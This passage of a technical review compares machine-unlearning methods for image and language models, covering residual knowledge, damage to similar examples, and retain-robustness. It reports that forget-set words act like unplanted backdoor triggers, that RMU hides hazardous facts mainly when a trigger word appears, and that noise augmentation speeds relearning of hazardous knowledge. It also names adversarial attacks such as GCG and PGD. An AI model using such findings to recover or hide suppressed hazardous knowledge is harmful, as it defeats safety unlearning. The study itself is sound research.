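where $x'$ is a randomly altered copy within distance $\tau$. If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 noisy copies and the retrained model recognises 75, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests leftover knowledge. A ratio of 1 does not prove that the models agree, because each could recognise 75 copies without their being the same 75.

The CIFAR-10 experiments tested unlearning half of one class from a ResNet-18. At a perturbation of about 0.03, more than 7 percent of the forgotten images still showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone left the residual-knowledge ratio about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent pushed it below 1 even without noise, which means it removed more knowledge than retraining would. These comparisons used random Gaussian noise, so they describe average behaviour on noisy images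 rather than the worst case an attacker could find.

The proposed remedy, RURK, trains on retained images as usual while raising the loss on altered copies of forgotten ones:

$$L=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell(x,y)-\frac{\lambda}{N_f}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\frac1v\sum_{x'}\ell(x',y)$$

Here $v$ is the number of altered copies per image, which was 1 in the main tests, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the forgetting term. RURK kept the ratio near 1 for very small perturbations and lowered it for larger ones. Its error on the forgotten images was 14.6 percent and its test accuracy was 92.6 percent, compared with 9.5 and 93.3 percent for the retrained model.

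According to the paper, RURK is close to the reverse of adversarial training because it trains the model to fail on altered images. That may be right for the forgotten images, but the model still has to recognise the other half of the class. Internal alignment, by contrast, would preserve the residual knowledge if it preserved the original model's behaviour around every image.

### Harm to similar images

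Dolgova and Stich (2026) show in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that unlearning most harms images that resemble the forgotten ones. They first prove this for gradient ascent in a linear model. If $x_f$ is the forgotten example and $x_q$ a retained one, the extra error on $x_q$ compared with retraining is roughly proportional to $(x_q\cdot x_f)^2$. For feature vectors of length 1, a retained example with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the forgotten one therefore has about 16 times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.2.

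They then removed half the images of couches from a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100. The results, in percent accuracy, were:

| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Test couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

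Overall accuracy barely reflects the damage because only 100 of the 10,000 test images show couches, so losing 18 points on them lowers total test accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Influence unlearning nearly matched the original model in the flower experiment, but here it misclassified a quarter of the couch images that the model was supposed to retain. The two experiments used different networks, but together they suggest that a method can have good average results for features and still seriously reduce accuracy on a particular class.

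More training on the retain set may not fully repair this harm. Dolgova and Stich prove that, for a simple model that forgets using random labels, such training can make the model match a retrained one again on every retained example but still leave errors on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones. An alignment loss applied only to retained images might have the same weakness.

The paper's own method, Local Teacher Distillation, replaces the random labels with the predictions of a small teacher network trained on the retained images most similar to the forget set. The student network is trained to match those predictions on the forgotten images. It classified 53.4 percent of the forgotten couches correctly, against 47.4 percent for the retrained model. When the teacher was trained on random retained images instead, it classified almost none of the forgotten couches correctly, and the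 student's accuracy on them fell to 20.0 percent.

These measurements use clean images. Attacks could make the local damage worse, since a small perturbation is enough to cause an error on a couch image that the model classifies correctly by only a narrow margin.

### Evidence from robust training without unlearning

Alignment can improve performance on corrupted images when the student trains on such images. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) started a teacher and a student from the same pretrained transformer. The frozen teacher received clean images, and the student received the same images with noise, blur or missing pixels. The student learned to match the teacher's summary feature for the whole image, its features for each patch, and the attention weights that determine how much each patch contributes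 to the summary. These weights differ from the attention maps used in the unlearning experiments.

After further training with labels, the students were more accurate on ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet, than a model trained only with labels on the same kind of distorted images. Accuracy under the most severe version of each distortion, in percent, was:

| Training | 90% of pixels missing | Noise | Blur |
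|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.26 | 82.56 | 80.08 |
| Summary feature | 81.21 | 84.05 | 83.56 |
| Summary feature and attention | 81.39 | 83.93 | 83.82 |
| Summary feature, patches and attention | 81.94 | 84.64 | 83.94 |

Most of the gain came with the summary feature. Adding attention changed accuracy by +0.18, −0.12 and +0.26 points. These differences are too small to show a clear effect, since the results for missing pixels and noise varied by about 0.3 points from the random distortions alone. Some of the overall gain may come from the extra 25 passes of training on distorted images, which the labels-only model did not have.

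Alexis and colleagues trained a student to produce the same features for a blurred photograph as the teacher does for the sharp one, so the loss directly rewards features that resist blur. The unlearning methods usually give the teacher and student the same image, so their losses do not reward this. Alexis and colleagues also trained a separate student for each distortion, so the benefit was specific to that distortion.

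Another reason for caution is that a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied students that learn to match a robust teacher's predictions on attacked images. For each architecture, they trained 60 models, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger network, out of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

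Lee and Chung argue that these hard images explain why some robust teachers fail. A large teacher may classify them confidently using features that the small student cannot represent. To match that confidence, the student memorises irrelevant details of the images, which makes it easier to attack. The student does not need to do this when the teacher is uncertain about the hard images. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network, and in their experiments a teacher's uncertainty on the hard images predicted the student's robustness well.

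An unlearning student usually has the same architecture as its teacher, so it can represent the same features. But Lee and Chung found that even a teacher with the same architecture can harm a student's robustness. During adversarial training, robustness on test images often peaks and then declines. This decline was smaller in students of a teacher saved at its peak and larger in students of a teacher saved at the end of training. An original model that was trained too long could therefore be a poor teacher of robustness.

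This finding does not justify using an untrained teacher. Lee and Chung's good teacher gives uncertain predictions only on the hard images and correct ones on the rest, whereas an untrained network has not learned to classify any of them. Their students also match the teacher's predictions, so the finding may not apply to students that match features.

### How to test the effect of alignment

A fair test should start from a network that is already somewhat robust. At the usual perturbation size, PGD reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to almost zero, so neither unlearning nor alignment could change it much. The original model should therefore undergo adversarial training, and the retrained model should get the same training without the forget set. A second experiment could use ordinary networks and much smaller perturbations.

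The two main students should differ only in the alignment loss, with the same learning rate, batches and other loss weights. Those other weights differed in the loss comparison by Wang and colleagues, which suggested that any strong restraint on the student might help. A third student should therefore have a penalty on weight changes instead of alignment. A fourth should train only on the retain set, to show how much fine-tuning alone reduces robustness.

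The researchers should save each student after every pass and compare the versions whose error and membership scores on the forget set are closest to the retrained model's. Comparing the students after a fixed number of passes would be misleading, because a student that has forgotten less may have changed less and could be more robust for that reason alone.

Each student needs a separate attack that uses its own gradients. AutoAttack and a PGD attack with many steps and several random starts would be suitable. Accuracy should fall to nearly zero when the allowed perturbation becomes very large. If it does not, the attack is probably failing or the model has collapsed. Accuracy on corrupted images needs separate tests.

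Here is an example of how to read the results, with invented figures:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84 | 50 |
| Retrained | 83 | 48 |
| Output loss only | 80 | 40 |
| Output loss and alignment | 82 | 46 |

Unlearning with only the output loss lowers adversarial accuracy by ten points, from 50 to 40 percent. Retraining lowers it by two points, to 48 percent, so the other eight points of damage are avoidable. Alignment prevents six of those eight, which brings the score to 46 percent. Only about one of the six points comes from better clean accuracy. Half of the images that the output-only student classifies correctly are still classified correctly under attack. At that rate, the aligned student would score 41 percent under attack, so the other five points or so come from greater resistance to the attack.

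With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 50 percent, the standard error from the choice of images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{10{,}000}}=0.005$$

or 0.5 percentage points. Differences between training runs can be much larger. In one of Liang and Li's tests of gradient ascent, clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across three runs. If adversarial accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points, five independent runs per method would give the difference between two averages a standard error of about 1.9 points. That would be enough to detect a six-point benefit but not a one-point benefit. Using the same original models and forget sets for both students would probably reduce the error.

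Researchers should also break down the results by how similar each test image is to the forget set. Otherwise, the average could hide a student model that matches the retrained model overall but is much more vulnerable to attacks on images of the couches it was supposed to keep.

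## Does aligning hidden states keep language models robust after unlearning?

Retain-robustness tests on language models allow a rough comparison between methods that preserve hidden features on retained text and methods that match only outputs on that text.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that a single word from the forget set can sharply reduce an unlearned model's accuracy on ordinary questions. They tested a version of the chat model Zephyr-7B whose knowledge of dangerous biology and cyberattacks had been removed with RMU, which steers forgotten features to a random point. They replaced one random wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", leaving out 265 questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT" because the new option might have been correct. The unlearned model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, to near chance. The original model's accuracy generally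 rose, presumably because an irrelevant option is easy to rule out.

They also put two questions in one prompt, one about a fictional author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should remember. A retrained model got the first wrong and the second right. A model unlearned with preference optimisation refused to answer either. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set, answered both correctly because it failed to forget the first author.

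### Nine methods under the same test

Dang and colleagues ran the "SARS-CoV-2" test on nine unlearning methods. They used the biology and cybersecurity texts of WMDP as forget sets and Wikipedia articles from Wikitext as the retain set. Three methods, RMU, Adaptive RMU and Random Steering Vector, match the original model's features on retained text at layer 7.

The other six combine three ways of forgetting with two output-only retain losses. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the forgotten text relative to the original model, while SimNPO lowers it without using the original model as a reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also rewards refusals such as "I don't know". The retain loss is either the KL divergence from the original model's predictions or the squared error between log-probabilities.

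The results on Zephyr-7B, in percent accuracy on MMLU, were:

| Method | Matched on retained text | Ordinary questions | With the inserted term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | Features | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | Features | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Random Steering Vector | Features | 56.6 | 48.8 |
| NPO, KL | Outputs | 55.8 | 29.4 |
| NPO, squared error | Outputs | 56.2 | 43.2 |
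| DPO, KL | Outputs | 53.7 | 40.8 |
| DPO, squared error | Outputs | 53.5 | 24.9 |
| SimNPO, KL | Outputs | 55.9 | 33.3 |
| SimNPO, squared error | Outputs | 55.9 | 31.2 |

Dang and colleagues report that accuracy falls by an average of 23.3 percent for methods that match features and 43.3 percent for those that match only outputs. These reductions are relative to the original model's accuracy, so a fall from 60 to 30 percent counts as a 50 percent reduction. In percentage points, the average falls are about 13 and 26. The reported averages differ slightly from the paper's other figures. The accuracies in the table give 22.3 percent for the feature-matching methods, and the six rates listed for the output-only methods average 43.5 percent.

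Little of this drop comes from a general loss of knowledge. Inserting the term lowered accuracy by an average of 10 points for the feature-matching models and 21 points for the output-only models, relative to each model's own accuracy on ordinary questions.

The groups came out in the same order when Dang and colleagues attacked the questions with four standard methods. GCG adds a string of tokens chosen with the help of gradients, TextBugger and DeepWordBug alter individual characters, and TextFooler swaps words for synonyms. Averaging their results within each group gives, in percent accuracy under attack:

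| Attack | Original model | Feature-matching methods | Output-only methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 40.3 | 37.1 | 33.1 |
| TextBugger | 33.6 | 30.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 39.6 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| TextFooler | 52.9 | 49.7 | 42.4 |

The feature-matching models lead by four to seven points, compared with 1.5 points on ordinary questions. The scores differ by multiples of about 0.35 points, which suggests that each is based on fewer than 300 questions and has a standard error of nearly three points.

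### How much of the gap comes from alignment?

The feature-matching methods also steer the features of forgotten text towards a target, while the others lower the probability of that text, so any difference in robustness could come from the forget loss, the retain loss or the strength of either. *Leak@k* (2025) describes the same pairing more widely, with RMU's forget loss used alongside RMU's retain loss, while other methods use ordinary training on retained text or no retain loss.

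The groups also overlap. By the reported rates, Adaptive RMU lost 30.2 percent of the original accuracy and NPO with squared error lost 27.8.

Dang and colleagues varied the retain loss while keeping the forget loss fixed, but only between the two output-only versions. Accuracy on the altered questions was 14 points higher with squared error than with KL under NPO, 16 points lower under DPO, and about the same under SimNPO. The weights on the retain losses also differed, so even these comparisons are not perfectly controlled. A direct test of alignment would combine NPO's forget loss with RMU's retain loss and compare the result with ordinary NPO at the same level of forgetting.

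Results on other models weaken the case further. Dang and colleagues tested RMU and NPO with KL on two more models:

| Model | RMU, ordinary | RMU, inserted term | NPO, ordinary | NPO, inserted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3 | 34.4 | 53.8 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2 | 27.2 | 56.5 | 31.4 |

On Llama-3-8B, the term lowered RMU's score by 26 points and NPO's by 28, so RMU's higher score comes mainly from its higher accuracy on ordinary questions. On Mistral-7B, RMU lost more points than NPO and ended with a lower score. The large advantage on Zephyr-7B therefore does not appear on either model.

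RMU's results vary between runs, even on Zephyr-7B. Thaker and colleagues' RMU model fell to roughly 29 percent, while the one Dang and colleagues tested scored 47.3 percent. That difference is larger than the 13-point gap between the two groups of methods. Different training settings may explain it, or the inserted text may have differed, since Dang and colleagues' sample prompt uses "SARS-CoV-19" but their main text uses "SARS-CoV-2".

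A 2026 experiment provides independent evidence. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made Llama-3.2-3B forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They then asked about distant topics, such as other accidents, and asked unrelated questions containing words from the forget set, such as the depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep. Accuracy, in percent, was:

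| Method | Trained on retained data to match | Distant topics | Questions with forget-set words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 47.6 | 70 |
| GradDiff | Correct answers | 18.8 | 42 |
| NPO | Correct answers | 38.0 | 58 |
| PDU | Correct answers | 34.0 | 64 |
| RMU | Original features | 44.8 | 56 |
| JensUn | Original outputs | 43.2 | 64 |
| JensUn++ | Original outputs | 43.2 | 70 |

RMU did best of the unlearned models on distant topics but second worst on questions containing a forget-set word. JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed, matches only outputs on retained data and did no worse on those questions after unlearning. The methods also differ in how they forget, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the retain loss. It does show that feature alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for retain-robustness.

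### Why can one word do so much damage?

Dang and colleagues explain the damage by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack. Nobody plants a trigger, but words that keep appearing in the forget set can come to act as one:

1. The forget loss trains the features of every token in the forget set to move towards a target, which for RMU is a fixed random point.
2. Some words, such as "SARS-CoV-2", are common in the forget set and rare or absent in the retain set. The model can lower the loss by linking those words themselves to the target.
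3. When such a word appears in an ordinary question, its features move towards the target. Attention passes the disturbance on to later tokens, including the one where the model chooses its answer.

The retain loss could break this link, but only if the retained texts contain the word. Wikitext dates from 2016, four years before the virus got its name, so training on it could not have taught the model to preserve the word's features.

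Peleg and colleagues' results fit this account closely. They asked a model unlearned with RMU ten harmless questions containing "Challenger", and it produced gibberish for all ten. When they wrote "challenger" in lower case, it gave plausible, though often wrong, answers, so the model had learned to react to the capitalized spelling.

The forgetting also depended on the word "Challenger". On questions that named the shuttle, the model unlearned with RMU revealed only 4 percent of the facts it was supposed to forget. When Peleg and colleagues added indirect questions, which described the disaster without naming the shuttle, the figure rose to 80 percent. For NPO, adding indirect questions raised the figure by only 12 points. RMU had evidently suppressed the facts mostly when the name appeared, which supports Dang and colleagues' view that unlearning hides knowledge when a trigger is present.

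The choice of target vector can also affect answers to other questions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness inside the model. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B still unlearned the intended material, and the change improved their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

The backdoor account is less well supported for output-only methods, because their forget loss sets no target for the features. Dang and colleagues argue that the two kinds of forgetting are equivalent because raising the loss has the same effect as adding noise to the features. They show that if the loss curves upwards around a forgotten text's features, adding small random noise of variance $\mu$ raises the expected loss by about $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. But this shows only that noise raises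 the loss, which can also rise when the features shift in one consistent direction.

### What the theorem explains

Dang and colleagues also model how a disturbance in the features reaches the output. Let $z$ be the features of an ordinary question at some layer, and let the inserted word change them to $z+\epsilon$. They assume that $\epsilon$ is small and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\eta$ in every direction. If $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the features, the change in the output is approximately $J^{\top}\epsilon$, so

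$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \eta J^{\top}J)$$

In the earlier one-unit example, the readout $J$ is 1 for model A and 10 for model B. If $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 for model A and 1 for model B.

Dang and colleagues left the layers above layer 7 unchanged, so if the student's features at layer 7 match the original model's on an ordinary question, the theorem's $J$ also matches. Matching only the outputs doesn't ensure this, which is a good argument for alignment. But $\eta$ depends on how far an inserted word moves the features, and a loss computed on texts without the word doesn't capture that movement.

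The assumption of random noise fits poorly with the backdoor account, because if a trigger moves features towards a fixed target, the changes should have a consistent direction and a nonzero mean. To support the assumption, Dang and colleagues plot the changes along their two main directions and find a roughly normal cloud centred near zero. However, standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, which would centre the cloud at zero whatever the true mean. The formula also applies to the original model, but inserting "SARS-CoV-2" changes that model's features and raises its accuracy, so random variation alone cannot explain the harm.

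To test the theory, Dang and colleagues kept the layer fixed and varied the steering coefficient $c$, which sets how far away RMU's target is. Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as $c$ rose, and Adaptive RMU's equivalent setting had the same effect. Dang and colleagues recommend unlearning at an early layer because deeper layers need a larger coefficient to forget effectively. The result supports the link between stronger steering and weaker robustness, but a fixed shift towards the target would also produce it, so it does not confirm the assumption of random noise.

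### Matching noisy features

The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), changes the target of the retain loss. RNA runs each retained text through the frozen original model, takes the features at one layer, and adds fresh random noise $\delta$ with variance $\nu$. A feature-matching student is trained to match these noisy features. An output-only student is trained to match the predictions that result when the noisy features pass through the rest of the original model.

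On Zephyr-7B, RNA recovered an average of 66.3 percent of the lost accuracy for feature-matching methods and 51.7 percent for output-only methods. The output-only methods had lost more, so they gained more in absolute terms, about 15 points compared with 9. The benefit varied widely between methods, with DPO with squared error rising from 24.9 to 56.0 percent and NPO with squared error only from 43.2 to 46.3. Dang and colleagues tried at least ten noise levels for each method and reported the best, which probably inflates the averages.

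Robustness improved as the noise increased, then declined. The output-only methods were more sensitive to the noise level, so a developer would have to tune it for each model and method.

A second theorem estimates the probability that noise cancels the harm from an inserted word. If $r$ is the size of the loss gradient with the word divided by its size without the word, the estimate is

$$P\approx\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right)$$

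With $\eta=\nu$ and $r=1$, this gives 35 percent, and more noise can raise it only towards 50 percent. The proof contains a slip. Adding the variances gives $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, not the formula's $1+r$, and correcting this lowers the example to 30 percent. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the finished model's features are noisy when it answers a question. RNA adds noise only during training, so the theorem does not describe the model people would use. The theorem also predicts a plateau at high noise, whereas Dang and colleagues observed a decline.

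A short calculation shows what the noise does to feature matching. With $h$ for the student's features, $h^0$ for the original's and $d$ for the number of hidden units,

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\|h-(h^0+\delta)\|^2=\|h-h^0\|^2+\nu d$$

The last term is constant, so the ideal student still matches the original features exactly. RNA only shifts the target slightly at each training step. Even so, Adaptive RMU's accuracy on the altered questions rose from 43.3 to 56.6 percent with RNA. Two students can therefore have the same forget loss and the same average target features, yet differ by 13 points in robustness.

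This suggests that robustness depends on how the student behaves near the retained examples as well as on them, as with models A and C in the one-unit example. RNA may help by discouraging solutions as fragile as C, but it doesn't show that inexact features are better for a student.

Ordinary ways to prevent overfitting had mixed results. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised SimNPO with KL from 33.3 to 45.4 percent, above RNA's 41.9, but lowered NPO with KL from 29.4 to 24.8. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, brought NPO with squared error to 58.7 percent, but that model was robust because it had hardly forgotten anything. It still scored 51.9 percent on the hazardous questions, close to the original model's 54.4.

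### Where the noise fails and what it costs

RNA also fails against some triggers. Dang and colleagues inserted phrases of increasing length from the forget set, choosing those most similar to the documents they came from. RMU's accuracy fell from 52.7 percent with two-word phrases to 41.8 percent with sixteen-word phrases. Adding RNA lowered RMU's accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points at every length. RNA raised the accuracy of NPO with KL by 22.9 points on two-word phrases but only 7.0 points on sixteen-word phrases.

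Part of the benefit may come from weaker forgetting. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the hazardous questions, which should stay low, rose by up to about three points with RNA. On Llama-3-8B with NPO, it rose from 27.9 to 33.2 percent, while accuracy on the altered MMLU questions rose from 26.2 to 47.3. But weaker forgetting cannot explain every gain, because on Mistral-7B with RMU, accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed at 31.7 percent while robust accuracy rose from 27.2 to 42.2.

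The trade-off was clearest in a test on news articles, where Dang and colleagues used a version of RMU that forgot too much. Its memory score was 13.7 for forgotten articles and 18.0 for retained ones, compared with 64.2 for both in the original model. Adding RNA at the highest noise level raised the scores to 53.9 and 51.0, largely undoing the unlearning.

RNA models also relearned hazardous knowledge faster, from both forget-set texts and unrelated Wikipedia text. Dang and colleagues suggest that the noise smooths the loss and so makes later training easier. Improving retain-robustness can therefore reduce resistance to relearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also treats retain-robustness and resistance to relearning as separate problems.

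The models mostly kept their ordinary abilities. MMLU accuracy on Zephyr-7B changed by less than a point, as did many scores on tests of common sense and science, though TruthfulQA scores fell by as much as 2.6 points for some output-only methods. Protection against words from the forget set did not reliably extend to other attacks. Under the GCG attack, RNA raised RMU's score from 33.6 percent to the original model's 40.3, but lowered the score of NPO with squared error from 40.7 to 34.3.

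### Teaching the model harmless uses of the word

If a word becomes a trigger because it appears only in the forget set, a more direct remedy is to include harmless uses of it in the retain set. Peleg and colleagues built a training set called SUITE on this principle. To limit what the model forgets along with the Challenger disaster, SUITE includes questions about the shuttle's earlier flights, questions about other things called Challenger, and questions on unrelated subjects that are phrased like the forbidden ones.

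Training on SUITE instead of a simpler set raised RMU's average accuracy across all retained questions from 46.9 to 49.8 percent, close to the original model's 51.1, and GradDiff's from 23.8 to 45.2 percent. However, RMU failed to remove the forbidden facts with either set, as the model still correctly answered at least one version of the questions about each fact.

It is less clear which of the added questions matter. JensUn++ scored 68 percent on questions that use forget-set words in unrelated ways when Peleg and colleagues left such questions out of training, and 62 percent when they included them. They suggest that the questions about the shuttle already supplied enough harmless uses of "Challenger". JensUn++ was also poorly suited to this test, because it had matched the original model's 70 percent even with the simpler training set and so had no lost performance to recover.
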